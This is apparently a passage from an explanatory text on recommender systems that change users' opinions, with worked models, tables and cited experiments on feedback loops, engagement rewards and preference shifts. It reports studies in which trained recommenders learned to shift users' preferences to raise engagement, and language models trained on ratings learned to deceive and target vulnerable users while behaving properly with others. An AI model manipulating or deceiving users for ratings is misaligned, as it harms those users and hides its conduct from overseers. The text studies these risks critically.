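Here x₀ is the user's original taste, a is how strongly the current opinion persists, b is how strongly the recommendation influences it, and the noise stands for everything else that happens to the user. This is a one-person version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which describes how opinions change in groups.

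If the recommender always matches the current opinion, so that u = x, the equation becomes

x′ = (a + b)x + (1 − a − b)x₀ + noise.

The records now determine only the sum a + b, so Ana (a = 0.5, b = 0.4) and Tom (a = 0.8, b = 0.1) produce the same data. This is the regulator's ambiguity with a gain of −1, though applying it to a person's opinions is an inference.

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion under matching | 0.9x + 0.1x₀ + noise | 0.9x + 0.1x₀ + noise |
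| Long-run opinion if x₀ = 0 and u is always 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total effect of a one-point shock under matching | 10 | 10 |
| Total effect of the same shock if u stays at x₀ | 2 | 5 |

The last two rows show how far a single event shifts the opinion from x₀, summed over all later days. Under matching, nine tenths of the previous day's shift remains each day, which gives a total of 10 for both users. Without the recommender's support, the total would be 2 for Ana and 5 for Tom. The recommender produces 80% of Ana's lasting change of taste and half of Tom's, but these shares can't be calculated from its records.

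The gap does no harm if the recommender only has to predict tomorrow's opinion and match it. It matters to anyone who wants to know what users would like without the recommender, or how a different recommender would affect them. Matching slows the opinion's return to x₀ but doesn't push a single user in any direction on average. The recommender does push users when it can't match their opinions exactly, or when it gains by changing their opinions.

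### A news feed with two kinds of article

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) studies a reader whose opinion follows the equation above, on a scale from −1 to 1. Every article takes one of the two extreme positions, and the reader clicks on it with probability (1 + xu)/2. The recommender observes only the clicks. With probability 1 − ε it offers the position that has had the higher share of clicks so far, and with probability ε it offers the other. Each headline influences the reader, whether or not the reader clicks on it.

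In the simulations, the feed usually settled on one position. The reader's long-run opinion then averages

[(1 − a − b)x₀ ± b(1 − 2ε)] / (1 − a),

with a plus sign if the feed favours positive articles and a minus sign if it favours negative ones. If the reader starts out neutral, the two outcomes are about equally likely, and luck in the early clicks decides between them. The table applies the formulas to Ana and Tom, with x₀ = 0.

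| ε | Ana's opinion | Ana's click rate | Tom's opinion | Tom's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.72 | 82% | ±0.45 | 70% |
| 0.25 | ±0.40 | 60% | ±0.25 | 56% |
| 0.50 (random articles) | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

For these readers, the entire gain in clicks comes from the change in opinion. If articles had no influence, both would stay neutral and click on half the articles they saw. Rossi and colleagues showed that, for a given reader, the relation between extra clicks and distorted opinion doesn't depend on ε. More randomness reduces both, and no value of ε produces extra clicks without distorting opinion.

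The recommender's estimates are also correct. At ε = 0.05, if Ana has settled at 0.72, she clicks on 86% of positive articles and 14% of negative ones. The shop that charged 4 would have discovered its mistake by trying another price, but here showing an occasional negative article only confirms the estimate, because the feed has changed Ana's taste to match it. If her early clicks had gone the other way, the feed would have given her the opposite taste, and the estimates would have been just as accurate.

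A strong original opinion gives some protection. With a = 0.7, b = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, readers who start within 0.45 of neutral can settle on either side of it. Someone who starts at 0.33 ends up at 0.52 on average if the feed favours positive articles, and at −0.08 if it favours negative ones.

All of this assumes that people click on what they agree with. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out that people also engage with content they find offensive or enraging, so a feed that maximises clicks might not simply reinforce existing opinions.

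### Many users and a reward for engagement

When users influence one another, a recommender can shift some of their opinions a lot without planning ahead. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, simulated 1,000 networks of 20 users who influence one another and all receive the same recommendation. One recommender offered the users' average opinion at each step. The other used an exact model of how opinions would evolve to plan 50 steps ahead. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average user's opinion moved only about 0.5% from where it would have settled without a recommender, but the largest shifts were 91.6% with the averaging recommender and 92.5% with the planning one.

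But planning made a clear difference in one network, which contained an extremist whom the other users ignored and whose opinion never changed. Since one recommendation had to suit everybody, the planner moved the moderate users towards the extremist. Compared with the simple rule, planning reduced the mismatch between opinions and recommendations by 57% and increased the average shift in opinion by 24.9%.

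*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated 500 users of an endless video feed, who could like, dislike or ignore each item and choose when to stop watching. The recommender gave each user a separate feed, based on past likes, viewing time and general popularity. When it strongly favoured what had worked before, a population that started out mostly neutral became more extreme. The average squared opinion rose by 69% and the spread of opinions by 34%. In a population that was already polarised, both measures fell slightly. At an intermediate setting, a nearly neutral item sometimes went viral and drew opinions together.

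A designer could try to prevent such effects by penalising them in the recommender's objective. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, worked out when this succeeds. For one user with an original taste of zero, the cost at each moment is

qx² − exu + ru²,

where q penalises extreme or displaced opinions, e rewards engagement and r penalises strong recommendations. Completing the square turns this into

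r(u − ex/2r)² + (q − e²/4r)x².

If q is greater than e²/(4r), the cost can't be negative, and the best controller keeps opinions stable. If q is smaller, the platform may profit from extreme opinions. With q = r = 1, the safe limit for e is 2. Suppose e is 3 and, as their model allows, the opinion changes at a rate of u − 2x. A recommender that sets u = 2.1x then makes the opinion grow forever, at a cost of −0.89x², so the platform's gain increases as the user becomes more extreme. Real opinions can't grow without limit, so the example isn't a forecast, but it shows that the objective no longer matches what the designer wanted.

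Other bad weights lead to different failures, including cases where there is no best policy because every policy can be improved on. An extended version, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), adds a penalty on the squared distance between recommendation and opinion. This penalty need not restrain the recommender, because penalising mismatch also rewards agreement. With q = r = 1, the limit on e stays at 2 however large the penalty is.

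The condition involves only the weights, so a designer can check it without knowing how easily users change their minds. But computing the controller requires that knowledge, which Mariano and Frasca assume is available. A platform that had always matched its users' opinions couldn't learn this from its own records.

### Evidence that systems shift people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender would learn to change users' preferences when doing so raised engagement. Their simulated users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so moving users towards those tastes increased engagement. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. A third also planned ahead, but its objective included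 how well its recommendations suited users' initial preferences and what the paper calls their natural preferences, which are those they would have developed with a random recommender.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
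| Long-term, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had produced and worst by the other two measures. Including those measures in the objective largely prevented the shift in preferences but lost some engagement. Carroll and colleagues built a setting that rewards manipulation, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy, but not how often real platforms offer the opportunity.

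Language models can learn something similar from ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. This is evidence that models can learn to steer users' feedback, which they may do without changing what users want.

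Experiments with real people show that conversations with chatbots can change views and preferences. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with language models shifted opinions relative to a control group, even when the models had no instructions to persuade. Opinions in the control group hardly moved, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two measurements. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people each discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Opinions changed for 31% of those who talked to a balanced chatbot, 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed and 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 30 people.

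The experiments closest to the recommender's problem concern emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for five minutes. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. People rated the AI's support as better than a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

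If everyone had received the partner they chose, a later preference for AI could have reflected either a lasting taste or the effect of the conversation. Random assignment separates the two, much as an outside signal does for a regulator, though this comparison is an inference. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. In it, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. The participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal.

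These experiments show that the influence b can be greater than zero in conversation. They provide less evidence about a, because comparing views before and after a single conversation doesn't show how long a change lasts. They also don't show that any deployed system has learned to cause such changes on purpose.

### Measuring influence without doing harm

A recommender could use the regulator's remedy and set u = x + v, where x is the user's opinion and v is a small random departure. If v and the daily noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the recommender can read opinions exactly, about 100 departures are enough to distinguish Ana's b of 0.4 from Tom's 0.1 by three standard errors. A real platform would need more, because clicks measure opinions much less precisely.

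The departures increase the variance of Tom's opinion by 1% and of Ana's by 16%, so the experiment most disturbs the people who are easiest to influence. Matching also makes each disturbance last longer, because the recommender keeps serving the altered taste. Unlike a regulator's probe, which wastes a little effort, a probe of someone's opinions can leave them with a view they wouldn't otherwise have held.

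Spreading the test over many users burdens each one less, but it can hide those most at risk. If 2% of users have a b of 0.4 and the rest have zero, the average is only 0.008. Detecting that average at three standard errors takes about 140,000 departures, and the result still wouldn't show which users are vulnerable.

Existing records may make some experiments unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of their simulated users on data from a mixture of recommenders. The model correctly ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the extra measures, though it overrated the one without them, scoring it 8.91 in total when the true figure was 6.33. They recommend this kind of simulation partly because trying unsafe recommenders on real people is costly and risky. They expect real platforms' records to usually come from many policies. Using such records resembles switching between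 regulators, and it would fail in the same way if all the old recommenders had followed users' opinions by the same rule.

Records can also mislead because people leave the platform. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 1,000 users in two nearly equal groups, one slightly more interested in the content than the other. Users who receive no suitable recommendation leave, and the newcomers who replace them tend to resemble those who stayed. Over time the less interested group shrinks to a small minority, so the average taste on the platform changes a great deal even though no individual user's taste has changed.

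Any measurement of influence also needs a baseline. A random recommender is convenient but not neutral, because an even mixture of articles pulls opinions towards the middle. The reader who started at 0.33, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, would move to 0.22 on a random feed.

Consent is easier to arrange in a study than on a platform. Participants in the emotional-support experiments knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can't tell which items are tests. A platform could at least ask people to opt in, limit how far tests depart from its usual recommendations, and exclude topics where a lasting change would be serious. It could also make the tests useful to the people who see them. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest ranking items so that users meet other viewpoints in content that otherwise suits their interests. If the platform randomised which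 viewpoint appeared, it could also learn about influence from the same items.

### Which taste should count

Even if we could measure the recommender's influence perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether it serves its users well. At ε = 0.05, Ana clicks on 82% of her articles, so the feed suits her present opinion far better than a random one would. With her original opinion, she had a 50% chance of clicking on any article, so the feed is no better than a random one by that standard.

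In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues show how much this choice matters with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, measured at each moment by his preferences at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, thereby choosing the preferences it will later have to satisfy.

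They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts, and find serious problems with all of them. The table gives five.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Manipulation can pay even with a single step |
| Those the person has at the start | The system may prevent or reverse a genuine change of mind |
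| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't aim to improve on them, as a good teacher would |
| All those the person could come to have | The only permitted action may be to do nothing |

A system that respects the original preferences may still change them. Another example from Carroll and colleagues is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Judged by his initial preferences, an assistant should encourage him to become a poet and keep him from quitting, however unhappy he is.

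Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system with a short horizon has no time to benefit from slowly changing a user's tastes, but it may choose clickbait, which raises engagement now and erodes the user's trust later. With a longer horizon, the system would take that loss of trust into account, but slower kinds of influence would also become worthwhile.

Influence is sometimes wanted, as when people go to teachers and therapists in order to change. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of Deliberative Polls, which many people consider legitimate. In these polls, members of the public discuss policy proposals with the help of balanced information and then give their views again. The experiment took its topics from the polls and randomly assigned participants to one of six models, one of twelve topics, and either a discussion or a control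 condition. Such a comparison can show whether a chatbot moves people in the same direction as informed discussion, but someone still has to decide whether informed discussion is the right standard.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective will resolve these conflicts. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of whether a person's earlier or later preferences should take priority.
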